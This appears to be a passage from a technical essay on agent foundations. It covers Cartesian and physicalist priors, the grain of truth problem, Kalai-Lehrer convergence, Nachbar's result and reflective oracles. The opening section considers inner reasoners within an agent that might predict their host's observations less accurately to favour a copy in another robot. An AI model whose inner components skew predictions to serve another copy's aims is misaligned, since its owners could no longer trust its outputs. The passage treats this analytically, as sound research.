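The worst case is as good as possible when these are equal, at $q = 3/16$, or about 0.19. The same calculation for Bob's inner reasoner gives 13/16, or about 0.81. So if both cameras are working, Alice expects blue and Bob expects red on a screen that both can see. The robots want the same thing, and their inner reasoners have the same priors and evidence. If both inner reasoners had cared about Alice's frame, both would have said 0.19.

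Hosts tend to promote inner reasoners that care about that host's observations, even if the robots run identical software. In that case, the same inner program could win in both robots, and by Kosoy and Appel's definition its only aim would be for its better-off copy to do well. But Alice compares her hypotheses only by how well they predict her own pixels, so a program that predicted them less accurately to help its copy in Bob would lose weight in Alice to one that didn't.

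This competition also limits the disagreement. Suppose both cameras keep working and the screen turns red half the time. If the inner reasoners keep giving the same predictions, then after twenty frames the weight of each has fallen by a factor of about 140 relative to a plain hypothesis that gives red a probability of 1/2. Disagreements of this kind should therefore fade when the same question comes up repeatedly, but they could last when it comes up only once, as with a simulator who plans to intervene on a single day.

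### Each kind of agent finds the other's view improbable

A Cartesian agent could also consider the hypothesis that it is a physicalist's program running somewhere in the universe. Kosoy and Appel argued that if the agent is intelligent, it will give this hypothesis very little weight at first. The Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every computable prior, including the one that makes a Cartesian agent reason like a selfish physicalist. But a description of that prior has to include the agent's source code, and the longer the code, the smaller the weight, so an agent using the Solomonoff prior may take a long time to do about as well as a physicalist.

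Intelligent agents have long code, at least if we measure intelligence as Kosoy and Appel do, by how unlikely a random policy is to do at least as well as the agent. If we draw random policies from a simplicity prior, we will pick the policy of an agent with 1,000 bits of code with a probability of at least about $2^{-1000}$, so that agent's intelligence can't be much more than 1,000 bits. An agent with an intelligence of a million bits must therefore have roughly a million bits of code or more. If it is Cartesian, its prior probability for physicalism is something like $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. If physicalism predicted each observation better by a hundredth of a bit, the agent would need about 100 million observations to accept physicalism.

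Conversely, a hypothesis that describes a Cartesian world in physicalist terms has to link the physical state to the agent's program, so it must also include the agent's code. Intelligent physicalists therefore give a small prior probability to *dualism*, the view that the agent stands apart from its environment.

An inner reasoner may avoid some of this penalty because it looks for its own program in the universe rather than its host's. If its program is much shorter than the host's, the host could learn physicalism from it sooner than by treating itself as a physicalist.

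Suppose Alice is Cartesian, Bobcat is a physicalist, and each has a million bits of code. Alice starts with odds of about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ to one against physicalism, and Bobcat with similar odds against dualism. If they could treat physicalism and dualism as competing answers to the same question, enough shared evidence would bring them to the same view, but overturning either prior would take around a million bits of evidence.

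However, Alice and Bobcat are considering different questions, because Alice's dualism gives Alice a special place in the world, while the dualism that Bobcat considers gives that place to Bobcat. Bobcat could state Alice's version in its own terms, but that would take Alice's million bits of code, so Bobcat would find it about as improbable.

Kosoy and Appel suggested that an agent could measure the length of hypotheses relative to its own source code. The code would then add almost nothing to a hypothesis's length, and a selfish agent would find dualism and physicalism about equally plausible. This might help a single agent learn, but it would make agreement harder. Alice and Bobcat would each measure length relative to their own code, so they would have different priors even if they used the same programming language.

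The argument about code length may not apply to agents with simplicity priors that account for limited computing power. Kosoy and Appel noted that such agents can be intelligent without long code. They thought a similar penalty might still arise, because translating between the two views could require a very large set of states.

### Can each agent's hypotheses include the other?

For Alice and Bobcat to agree because each knows how the other reasons, each needs a hypothesis that describes the other. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, an agent can't store an accurate, detailed model of a world larger than itself, and an inner reasoner has even less room than its host.

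Unlimited memory wouldn't be enough, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. Suppose Alice has a list of strategies that Bob might follow, and Bob has a list for Alice. Alice's best strategy, given her beliefs about Bob, may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best strategy may change to one that is missing from Alice's list. If she adds that one, her best strategy may change in turn.

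The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The best-known ideal Cartesian agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, doesn't solve it. AIXI's Solomonoff-style prior covers environments that a computer can approximate from below, but no computer can approximate AIXI itself in this way. An environment that contains a second AIXI therefore isn't among the first one's hypotheses, and the two aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

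In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed what would follow from a solution. In their model, players repeat the same game forever, see each other's moves and maximise their expected payoffs. If each player's beliefs meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and so give some weight to what the others are actually doing, the players' forecasts of future play merge with the truth. Their play also comes to resemble an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

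Kalai and Lehrer illustrated this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until its opponent defects, and then defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, the best response is another strategy of this kind, so the class contains its own best responses, though it is very small.

John Nachbar later showed why larger classes are difficult. In *matching pennies*, for example, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they don't. If both followed deterministic strategies and learned to predict each other perfectly, both would have to win every round, which is impossible.

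Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate Nachbar's result for a class of strategies in games like this one. No class can meet all four of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one whose moves always have at least some fixed probability under the randomising strategy.
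- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

### An oracle for questions about itself

*Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, provided a way around Nachbar's result. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, such as "Is this program more than 50% likely to output heads?" It must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals the stated figure, in which case it may answer at random.

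This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, because the program would do the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs heads exactly half the time, and the random answer is allowed.

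Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used such an oracle in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce, and proved that the agent's best policy is also computable with the oracle. The agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself. As a result, each agent's forecasts of what it will observe can merge with the truth even when other such agents are present.

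Agents' play can converge even if they disagree about things they haven't tried. But a Bayesian may think exploring is too dangerous, like the agents who stayed on their side of the locked door, so the 2016 work relied on agents that use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In the long run, each of these agents almost certainly plays a nearly best response to the others, even if it didn't know the game at the start.

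According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where players know the game and don't explore for its own sake. They filled this gap with a mixed strategy that gives some weight to every strategy computable with the oracle. A player who expects an opponent to follow this mixture learns to predict any opponent who uses one of those strategies. If all the players hold such beliefs and respond as well as they can, their play in any computable repeated game approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

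Nachbar's result doesn't apply to their class because the class violates the condition about deterministic strategies. It contains a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for what the *t*-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

The proofs require all the players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues found hard to justify. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and different oracles can assign them different probabilities. Sharing an oracle is therefore a substantial assumption about how the players reason, much like sharing a prior. Wyeth and colleagues suggested it might be reasonable for members of one culture or subagents within one mind. The second case might cover two inner reasoners in the same host,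 but it wouldn't cover one inside Alice and another inside Bob.

No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A computer can approximate some of these oracles better and better, but it can never determine how close its approximation is. An inner reasoner with a small share of its host's computing time would fall far short of this ideal.

### Predicting oneself as well

The players in these results have beliefs about one another but treat their own choices as separate from the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions. An earlier design, Joint AIXI, did this too, but its hypotheses did not include its own behaviour, and it failed to learn some sequences of actions and observations. The newer paper extends reflective oracles to agents that predict themselves. It also proves that an alternative exists, a universal predictor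 that can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor. With either tool, an agent's hypotheses can include the universe it is in, which the convergence theorem requires.

Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

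The result about play is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Each agent comes to act almost optimally given its own beliefs, including those about how its choices are connected with other agents' choices. Those beliefs have to fit what happens, but they can differ about what would have happened otherwise. For example, Alice and Bob might cooperate in every round because Alice thinks Bob would defect whenever she did, while Bob thinks Alice would retaliate later. If neither ever defects, neither will find out whether their belief is true.

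Even the agents' converged predictions are about different things. In this theory, a "universe" is a probability distribution over one agent's own sequence of actions and observations, so Alice's universe and Bob's describe different sequences even if the two live in the same world. Each can predict their own sequence perfectly without the two sharing a hypothesis about the world that produces both sequences. Physicalist hypotheses in Kosoy and Appel's sense don't have a separate version for each agent, so the convergence theorem doesn't settle whether two physicalists would come to accept the same one.
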